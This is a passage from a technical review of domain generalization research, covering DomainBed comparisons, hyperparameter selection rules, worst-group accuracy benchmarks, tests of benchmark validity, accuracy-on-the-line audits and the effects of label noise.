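| Leave-one-environment-out | 46.0 / 49.3 | 46.6 / 49.5 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Oracle | 72.3 / 72.7 | 73.1 / 72.8 | 30.0 / 65.2 |

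Only the last column tests reliance on the shortcut. For the other two, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour predicts the label correctly at most half the time across the pooled data, and ERM learns shape instead.

In the last column, both methods score about 10% under either rule that a practitioner could follow, the same as a colour-only classifier. With oracle selection, IRM scores 65.2%, close to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. At least one of the 20 settings made IRM mostly ignore colour and none did so for ERM, which shows that the objective can make a difference. But this isn't evidence that anyone could find that setting without labelled images from the test environment.

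Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation fails on Colored MNIST because the dataset has so few environments. When two are available for training, each model uses only one, so IRM has no differences between environments to compare. The scores near 50% in the first two columns probably have a related cause. Suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. A network trained on either one learns a colour rule that fails in the other, and the two accuracies average 15%. A network that has learned nothing scores about 50%, so cross-validation selects hyperparameters that prevent learning.

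Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a selection rule, and that researchers should label oracle results as such and limit access to the test environment. They also describe an alternative, which they attribute to the V-REx paper, of tuning the method on a different dataset, though how well this works depends on how closely the two datasets are related. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) reports that measures of conditional independence between learned features select models better than standard validation does. Such a rule requires no test data, but its reliability depends on the causal assumptions behind it.

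Benchmarks scored by worst-group accuracy have the same problem, though less obviously. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that selecting by worst-group validation accuracy is oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group labels. By that standard, JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds is an oracle result, and its score without group labels is 62.5%.

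Yu and colleagues also note that test data can influence a comparison even when the official rule excludes them, because researchers may narrow the range of hyperparameters after seeing earlier test results. They suggest requiring one hyperparameter setting to work in several test environments. On three environments of NICO++, oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each environment had its own setting and by 0.72 points when all three shared one. On the other three, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

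### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed software began with seven datasets and nine algorithms. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are synthetic. In the others, the environments differ in visual style (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet), source photo collection (VLCS) or camera location (Terra Incognita). The algorithms include ERM, IRM, four methods that match feature distributions across environments, and Group DRO, which in DomainBed reweights environments instead of groups defined by label and shortcut.

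Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment. They repeated the procedure three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy across all seven datasets for five of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Oracle |
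|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the selection rules. The choice of rule mattered more: ERM scored 3.2 points higher with training-environment validation than with leave-one-environment-out validation, and another 1.9 points higher with oracle selection.

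The gap between IRM and ERM varies widely across datasets. IRM's small average lead under oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST; on the other six datasets it averages 69.0%, against 70.7% for ERM. Under training-environment validation, most of IRM's average deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results they found for earlier methods, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. They acknowledge that the earlier methods might improve with the same changes, so the result does not refute those methods. However, it does mean that a gain over a weak ERM baseline is very little evidence for a new method.

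*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that the same pattern later appeared on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. It also cites a 2022 evaluation on ten datasets in which methods that used additional unlabelled data often did no better than strong ERM baselines.

### Pretraining and training length

Most networks in these comparisons start from weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. If the test environment also consists of photographs, the network may do well there because of this pretraining rather than anything it learned from the training environments.

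Yu and colleagues examined this by comparing two ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50. *Linear probing* trains only the last layer, while *fine-tuning* trains the whole network and so depends more on the new data. On Office-Home, linear probing did better (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, the two were almost equal when the test images were photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but linear probing was much worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%).

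This is not conclusive, because fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, as Yu and colleagues mention. But linear probing generally did best relative to fine-tuning in the test environments that most resembled ImageNet. When they switched to MoCo-v2, which pretrains on unlabeled images, linear probing lost its advantage on Office-Home (43.4% against 57.3% for fine-tuning).

They then re-evaluated ten algorithms with label-free pretraining, using two test environments at a time if the dataset had enough environments. The average accuracies and ranks of five of the algorithms are below.

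| Algorithm | Supervised ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1st) | 69.0 (1st) | 73.8 (1st) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3rd) | 65.4 (8th) | 71.8 (6th) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6th) | 65.7 (6th) | 71.8 (5th) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7th) | 67.9 (2nd) | 72.0 (2nd) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9th) | 65.5 (7th) | 71.6 (7th) |

Some of the changes in rank reflect small differences in score. With the vision transformer, second and seventh place are only 0.4 points apart. SWAD is the clearest exception to the rule that nothing beats ERM. It averages a network's weights over many training steps to find a flat region of the loss, and is not designed to find features that are invariant across environments.

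IRM's gap to ERM shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2, mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM's score rose from 33.9% to 39.1% and ERM's fell from 40.9% to 39.3%. Yu and colleagues trained on DomainNet for 15,000 steps because the loss had not converged at 5,000, so DomainBed may have stopped IRM too early on this dataset. But the new protocol also changed the pretraining and the hyperparameter search, so training length may not explain the smaller gap.

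Training length also affects comparisons on Colored MNIST. Qiao and Low (2024) found in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that after 5,000 steps, Group DRO was slightly behind IRM and V-REx but clearly better than ERM. After 20,000 steps, Group DRO had memorized the flipped labels, as ERM had, while IRM and V-REx mostly had not.

Batch size also affects IRM. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* evaluates seven IRM variants on seven datasets and concludes that earlier studies had overlooked batch size. Small batches gave better results than techniques designed for training with large ones. The paper also warns that a poor choice of test environments can make a model seem invariant when it is not, and recommends testing in a varied set. On Colored MNIST, this could mean checking that accuracy stays the same whether colour predicts the label correctly 10%, 50% or 90% of the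 time.

### Comparisons by worst-group accuracy

Joshi and colleagues made a similar comparison for methods that aim to improve worst-group accuracy. They trained more than 5,000 models to compare ERM with eight other methods on five datasets. For each method they tried 16 hyperparameter combinations, picked the best three by worst-group validation accuracy, and ran each with three seeds. All the results therefore depend on group labels in the validation set.

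Three of the methods are new here. SPARE clusters a model's outputs early in training to infer the groups. SSA trains a group predictor on the labelled validation set. PDE starts with a small balanced training set and gradually adds the rest of the data. Group balancing is resampling by group. Worst-group test accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
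|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| JTT | 83.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| EIIL | 83.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| SPARE | 91.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| SSA | 85.1 | 89.4 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
| DFR | 90.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| Group balancing | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | 85.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 70.1 | 67.6 |

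Unlike in DomainBed, ERM is clearly worse than most of the alternatives, especially on the three newer datasets. Methods that use group labels do best there, and group balancing, the simplest of them, is hard to beat. In Joshi and colleagues' table, it leads Group DRO by 2.4 to 4.4 points on four of the five datasets and is slightly behind on CelebA, although they write that it outperformed Group DRO on all five.

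ERM's scores on the older datasets are much higher than the 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Much of the difference probably comes from selecting ERM by worst-group accuracy too. A new method with 79% on CelebA would seem far better than the old baseline but no better than the new one. ERM's gain in worst-group accuracy on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy, from 94.8% in the earlier experiments to 83.4% here.

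For every method, the worst combination of hyperparameters within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best combination's worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues had reported poor results for many methods on UrbanCars. Careful hyperparameter selection improved worst-group accuracy on that dataset by 23% on average, so part of the failure they observed came from the choice of hyperparameters.

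Selecting hyperparameters takes about 100 times more compute for methods that infer the groups, because every combination of settings requires inferring groups and then training another model. To reduce the compute needed, Joshi and colleagues propose inferring groups for the labelled validation images and checking how many are correct. This accuracy correlated strongly with the final worst-group accuracy.

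The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew with the number of groups, from at most 5 points with four groups to 18 points with sixteen. Some of this growth is probably a statistical effect. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If its twelve minority groups all had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 65% on average. The validation set has only about 100 images per group, so selecting by worst-group accuracy is even noisier.

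SubpopBench compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and covers a wider range of changes in group proportions. Joshi and colleagues consider its datasets less challenging than their own, but they are not neutral because they created a competing benchmark.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The DomainBed rankings from 2020 are now mostly of historical interest, since the algorithms and the standard network have changed. DomainBed's main finding is still influential. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) uses it to motivate a similar study of models that combine several kinds of input.

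Recent controlled comparisons mostly agree with it. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which uses motion-sensor data, found no alternative objective that significantly beat ERM when models were selected on validation data from the training environments. The closest competitor, ERM++, was 0.8 points better than ERM in one of the two settings, and several objectives were significantly worse.

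*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 384 runs on four DomainBed datasets. ERM beat the proposed method on all four, by 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the paper claims neither a difference nor equivalence, because its main test gave $p = 0.125$. This is the smallest value that a two-sided exact test of the signs can give with four datasets ($2/2^4$), so even a method that won on all four could not reach significance at the usual 5% level. A comparison across four datasets therefore provides little evidence about datasets in general.

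Some papers report clear improvements, but the comparisons are not always equal. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports 88.4% on PACS against 86.7% for ERM, and 82.0% on VLCS against 77.6%, all with oracle selection. It reports no significant improvement on the synthetic datasets.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 86.4% for SAGM, 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. ERM scored 85.7% in the original DomainBed paper, and using that baseline would shrink SAGM's lead over ERM from 2.6 points to 0.7.

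*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) shows why baselines need rerunning. On Terra Incognita, the published scores were 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM, which adds an information bottleneck. When the researchers ran both methods themselves, ERM scored 49.0% and IB-ERM scored 50.3%. IB-ERM's lead fell from 10.3 points to 1.3, with a standard error of about 1.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares rules for choosing one of 51 checkpoints from each of 540 training runs with ERM, IRM, V-REx, Group DRO and CORAL. The researchers developed part of their rule on PACS, then kept it fixed for two other datasets. The results on those two are therefore better evidence than the pooled results, which the researchers call only descriptive.

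### How to interpret a tie with ERM

A tie with ERM on DomainBed may be very weak evidence against invariant learning, because several of the datasets may not contain a harmful shortcut for it to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that, except in Colored MNIST, changing the environment changes the images but probably not the relationship between image and label. Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts a tie in that case.

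A sceptic can reply that IRM does not clearly outperform ERM on datasets with a known shortcut either. Qiao and Low split the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets into two environments each, with twice as many minority images in one environment as in the other. With a validation set from the test distribution, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.5% for ERM, 78.5% for IRM and 78.3% for V-REx. On CelebA, IRM scored higher than ERM, at 75.4% to 71.7%, but the uncertainties were 4.3 and 2.9 points.

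This is better evidence for the sceptic, but the environments were very similar. Based on the group sizes, the background matches the bird in about 96.6% of the Waterbirds images in one environment and 93.4% in the other, compared with 90% and 80% for colour in Colored MNIST. Waterbirds labels are also much less noisy than Colored MNIST's, so the bird is a better cue than the background even for ERM. In Qiao and Low's Colored MNIST experiments, ERM was competitive when there was almost no label noise and fell behind as the noise increased.

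The evidence therefore suggests only that IRM can help when the core feature is noisy, the environments differ a lot, and there is a way to choose its penalty weight. There is no good reason yet to expect it to beat a well-tuned ERM on ordinary photographs from a few sources.

### A protocol for comparing methods

The following steps prevent most of the problems above. Their order matters because the selection rule affects everything after it.

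1. **Fix the selection rule before training.** Specify the validation data, the metric, the hyperparameter ranges and how to choose the checkpoint. In the 2026 evaluation of feature scaling, choosing checkpoints by validation accuracy instead of taking the last one added 0.97 points on average, as much as many claimed improvements. If the rule is an oracle, use it for every method and label the results accordingly.

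2. **Give ERM the same search budget.** Suppose that accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If validation reliably finds the best setting, the best of 20 will be about 2 points better on average than the best of 5, even for the same method. The budget should also include training length, augmentation and pretraining.

3. **Report several seeds.** It is better to repeat the entire search, as DomainBed does, than to rerun only the winning setting, because one method may simply have had a luckier search. On PACS, ERM scored 85.7% and IRM 84.4%, but the standard errors of 0.5 and 1.1 points mean that the difference of 1.3 is uncertain by about 1.2.

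4. **State which labels each method used, and where.** List environment labels, group labels and test-environment labels separately for training, for validation and for choosing the hyperparameter ranges. If a method uses group labels for validation, compare it with ERM selected using the same labels.

5. **Report both average and worst-group accuracy.** Where a benchmark has environments instead of groups, report the worst environment, since an average over environments can hide poor performance in one of them, as Salaudeen and Koyejo point out. On SpuCoSun, ERM had the highest average accuracy of all nine methods (96.0%) and the lowest worst-group accuracy (29.3%).

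## Checking that a benchmark detects reliance on the shortcut

A comparison that follows this protocol may still produce a different winner on another benchmark. Bell and colleagues found that deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, which shows objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation.

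Scores varied across methods on both benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the rankings don't disagree because all methods scored about the same on one of them. The individual ranks are less certain, because a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds when Bell and colleagues trained the methods themselves.

### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark and a way to measure each:

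- *ERM failure*: a network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: a benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

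Testing convergent validity requires knowing which benchmarks are similar. One way to compare them is by how much of their difficulty comes from the shortcut, which depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label and how hard the shortcut and the core feature are to learn. Mutual information, a common measure of correlation strength, doesn't account for how hard the features are to learn. If every background in Waterbirds were replaced by random noise, the recorded background labels would have the same mutual information with the bird labels as before, but no network could use the backgrounds.

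Their alternative is a statistic called $K$, which compares two versions of the same network. One version, $M_{ERM}$, uses ordinary training. The other, $M_{RW}$, uses reweighting by group size. With $X$ and $Y$ as the test images and labels of the worst group,

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{RW})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{ERM})}.$$

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the worst group consists of four waterbirds on land, and the two networks give these probabilities to the correct label:

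| Image | ERM | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.1512 |

The ratio of the products is 252, and its natural logarithm is 5.53, or 1.38 per image. A positive value means that the reweighted network predicts the group better, a value near zero means that reweighting makes little difference, and a negative value means that the reweighted network does worse. The formula gives a total that grows with the size of the group, but the published values are so small that they are probably averages per image.

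$K$ depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If ERM gave the fourth image a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, it would still classify one image in four correctly, but $K$ would rise from 1.38 to 2.36 per image. Two benchmarks with the same accuracy gap can therefore have quite different values of $K$.

Bell and colleagues checked the statistic $K$ by altering Waterbirds. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or made them solid grey. $K$ became less reliable when they corrupted the background labels. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by Group DRO gave almost the same values across datasets (a correlation of 0.97). But $K$ depends on the network as well as the dataset. On Colored MNIST, a network given only grayscale images would have a $K$ near zero because it cannot use colour.

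### Which benchmarks pass

The table gives their results for ten benchmarks, two of which are new. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants groups photographs by whether they come from Asia or Europe, which is hard to tell from the image. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher values are better.

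| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
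| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet backgrounds fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. They state no numerical cut-offs, but their verdicts imply that a spread across methods of 2.96 points is enough and 2.16 is not, a narrow margin. The Animals vs. Plants result is more informative, because the benchmark passes two of the three requirements even though its designers made sure it had no usable shortcut. Differences between groups and between methods are therefore not enough to show that a benchmark measures reliance on a shortcut.

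NICO++ has the same problem. Its ERM spread across groups is 11.14, close to that of Waterbirds, but its $K$ is −0.47. Some groups are hard, but giving rare groups more weight does not help with the hardest one. This probably explains much of the disagreement between NICO++ and Waterbirds.

Two of the negative verdicts are less secure than they look. The version of ImageNet backgrounds in SubpopBench, the software Bell and colleagues used, has no background labels, so the methods treat each class as a group. Its $K$ of −0.01 is therefore very weak evidence about whether backgrounds mislead networks. Bell and colleagues also note that values of $K$ from image networks and text networks are not comparable, but MultiNLI's convergent validity must depend on comparing them, because only two of the benchmarks are text.

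They suggest that practitioners calculate $K$ for their own dataset and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. In a test on eight datasets, this rule gave the best or joint best result on five, but most of the gains were small. On MetaShift it reached 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for resampling by group. Averaged over the eight datasets, the rule reached 71.8%, resampling 72.3% and Group DRO 71.5%. This is weak evidence for choosing a method by $K$, which seems more useful for finding out whether a dataset has a shortcut problem.

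### The objection to CelebA

CelebA has the highest $K$ and meets all three requirements, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking. Its gender attribute is binary and records an outside annotator's judgement of the photograph rather than the person's self-reported gender. They think that linking this attribute to hair colour reinforces ideas about gender that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

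This objection concerns whether the benchmark is acceptable, so a high validity score does not resolve it. The main argument for continuing to use CelebA is practical, since its correlation was not planted and many earlier results use it. That argument is weaker now that researchers have other natural datasets such as SpuCoAnimals, although Bell and colleagues did not test SpuCoAnimals. There is little reason to accept CelebA's label problems in a new benchmark merely to study hair colour.

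### When a shift exposes the shortcut

Bell and colleagues' tests all need group labels. Another line of work looks only at the accuracy of many models on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, credit Miller and colleagues with discovering that the two accuracies have a strong linear relationship on several benchmarks, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Formally, there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

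$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f))\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This transformation stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When $a$ is positive, better in-distribution models are also better out of distribution.

Many researchers took this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test data. Such a benchmark cannot distinguish a robust model from one that relies on the shortcut.

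The full study derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on the shortcut. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition: the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse out of distribution, or the shortcut's signal must become sufficiently weak relative to its noise.

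A simple invented model shows what "sufficiently" means. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, with both values equally common. The core feature is $y$ plus standard normal noise, and so is the shortcut in training. At test, the shortcut is $my$ plus the same noise, so $m$ is the fraction of its signal that remains. A classifier that uses only the core feature has accuracy $\Phi(1)$ everywhere. One that adds the two features has accuracy $\Phi(\sqrt 2)$ in training and $\Phi((1+m)/\sqrt 2)$ at test:

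| Remaining signal $m$ | Core feature only | Core feature and shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

At $m = 0.8$, the shortcut is weaker and the second classifier is less accurate, but it still beats the first. A benchmark with this shift would reward reliance on the shortcut. The ranking changes only when $m$ falls below $\sqrt 2 - 1$, or about 0.41. A drop in accuracy between training and test therefore doesn't show that a benchmark penalizes the shortcut.

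Accuracy on the line, where out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy across models, is a warning sign that a benchmark may not detect reliance on the shortcut. If the shift penalizes the shortcut, models that use it gain accuracy in distribution and lose it out of distribution, which lowers the slope of the line. If the line rises steeply, the model with the best in-distribution accuracy will usually also have the best out-of-distribution accuracy. ERM is trained for in-distribution accuracy, so its strong results in the DomainBed study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are expected.

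Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, meaning that models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are strongly correlated. The datasets came from two collections, DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A later study gives correlations for several of the usual splits: 0.81 for PACS with sketches as the test environment, 0.89 for Terra Incognita with one camera location held out, and 0.98 for a split of CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. These splits fail the audit's criterion. The reversed environment of Colored MNIST meets it by design.

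*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing the shortcuts in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds as simple and strongly shifting, and the shifts in DomainBed-style datasets as subtle and high-dimensional. For new natural benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events that change correlations abruptly, such as a pandemic.

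The line can rise even when the shortcut is harmful, because models also differ in how well they extract the core feature. In the invented model with $m = -1$, suppose a weak network does not use the shortcut and extracts the core feature with half the usual signal. It scores 69.1% both in and out of distribution. A strong network extracts the core feature with twice the usual signal and also uses the shortcut. It scores 98.3% in distribution and 76.0% out of distribution. The strong network is better on both, so the line rises. But without the shortcut it would have scored 97.7% out of distribution, nearly 22 points more. To detect this harm, a researcher has to compare models of similar quality that differ in how much they use the shortcut.

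### Subsets where better models do worse

An average over a whole test set can also hide a harmful shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a method called OODSelect that searches for test examples on which accuracy on the line fails. It has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same in-distribution data.
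2. Record which models classify each out-of-distribution example correctly.
3. Give each example a selection value between 0 and 1, collected in a vector $\mathbf{s}$.
4. For a chosen subset size $S$, adjust these values by gradient descent to minimize
$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}, \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}^{\mathbf{s}}) + \lambda\,(S - \lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert_1)^2.$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples. The second term keeps the subset near the chosen size. The table shows the largest subsets for which the correlation was still about −0.3 or lower.

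| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumour slides), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the complete set of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.85. On a selected 50,000 of them, it was −0.83.

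The method searches a huge number of possible subsets for one with a negative correlation, so it could find one by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues took several precautions against this. Most importantly, they split the models, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. If the selected examples reflected only chance errors by the first set of models, the negative correlation would mostly vanish in the last set, but it did not.

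The conclusions also held when selection and testing used different families of architecture, such as ResNets for one and vision transformers for the other, although the correlations changed in strength. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers, gave similar results. Random subsets of the same size usually kept the positive correlation of the full set. Subsets that the method selected independently at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. The method can also find almost nothing, as it did on PACS.

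These checks make it unlikely that the pattern arose by chance from the choice of models. They do not show how many examples are affected or why. The final models are new, but the images are the ones the method selected, so the result may not extend to new images.

The size of a subset can overstate how many images a shortcut affects. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 images and that models range from 70% to 90% in-distribution accuracy. As in-distribution accuracy rises, accuracy falls from 30% to 10% on 100 of the test images, stays at 80% on 500 and rises from 60% to 90% on the other 400. On the full set, accuracy rises from 67% to 77%. If the method drops the last 400 images, accuracy on the remaining 600 falls from 71.7% to 68.3%. The selected subset then contains 60% of the test set, although better models do worse on only 10% of it. The 77% subset size for chest X-rays is therefore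 not necessarily the share of patients whom a shortcut harms.

Wrong labels could make a better model appear to do worse even without a shortcut. In a two-class task, a model that recognizes the true class of a mislabeled image 90% of the time will match the recorded label 10% of the time, while a model that recognizes the true class 70% of the time will match the recorded label 30% of the time. Tests on new models would show the same pattern.

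Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues try to rule out label noise and general difficulty by examining the most frequently misclassified examples. They report correlations near zero for these examples, but their detailed results are less consistent. For the 1,000 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because no model got any of them right, which left no variation in accuracy to correlate. For the 7,500 hardest, it is −0.44.

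An experiment that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran for a different purpose gives better evidence against the label-noise explanation. They tested vision-language models, which can classify images from text descriptions without training on the benchmark. Among these models, higher in-distribution accuracy went with *higher* accuracy on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. If wrong labels were the main cause, better vision-language models should have done worse on these images too. The researchers caution that this result does not show that such models are robust, since the models may have been trained on the same public datasets.

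The shortcuts responsible are harder to identify. In the selected chest X-rays, 68% were labeled with a miscellaneous pleural condition, compared with 61% in the full set. The two sets also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. With tens of thousands of images, even small differences are statistically significant, and the difference in pleural labels seems too small to explain a reversed correlation. For the photographs, the researchers had AI models describe what distinguished the selected images, but they concede that the descriptions were not consistent or robust. OODSelect is therefore useful for finding images to examine more closely, but a negative correlation alone does not identify a shortcut.

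### Noisy labels can reverse the line

Whether the line slopes up or down also depends on how the models were trained. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they made no training errors. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy were also more accurate on the test images when the training labels had little noise, but less accurate when the labels had more.

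Sanyal and colleagues found the same with satellite images. They trained more than 400 models on a dataset in which the type of site correlated with its region of the world. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and the models fitted every label, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when models trained on noisy labels did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early.

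To fit a flipped label, a network has to use something other than the core feature, such as irrelevant details of that particular image. Sanyal and colleagues analyze this with a linear classifier whose inputs include signal features and *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. The shift changes only the nuisance features. Let $k$ be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in absolute value. Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, $\sigma$ the randomness of the shift, and $C$ the largest score that the classifier gives to any point before the shift. If $C \le k\tau\gamma$, the probability that the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

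$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}.$$

For example, when $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, the bound is zero with 20 nuisance features, which guarantees nothing. It rises to 71% with 40 features and to above 99.9% with 100. Using many irrelevant features can therefore cause severe failures out of distribution, even if each has a modest weight. More data may not help, because at a constant rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the paper's simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

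These results complicate the audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues. In the satellite experiments, the test set stayed the same and the training set always contained the shortcut, yet the line rose or fell depending on label noise and on whether the models had fitted that noise. Accuracy on the line therefore depends on the training data, the test data and the set of models. An audit that includes only models trained with early stopping could miss a problem that appears with longer training.

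### Checks to run before trusting a benchmark

No single statistic is enough to validate a benchmark, but the following checks cover the main ways a benchmark can give misleading results. The first four work only if the shortcut is known.

1. Find the rule that combines the core feature and the shortcut most accurately in training, and compare its test accuracy with that of a rule that uses only the core feature. If the combination still wins at test, the benchmark rewards reliance on the shortcut.

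2. Train a network that cannot see the shortcut, for instance on grayscale digits or birds against grey backgrounds. It should do better at test than the same network trained with the shortcut. If it does not, the benchmark cannot be expected to recognize a method that removes the shortcut.

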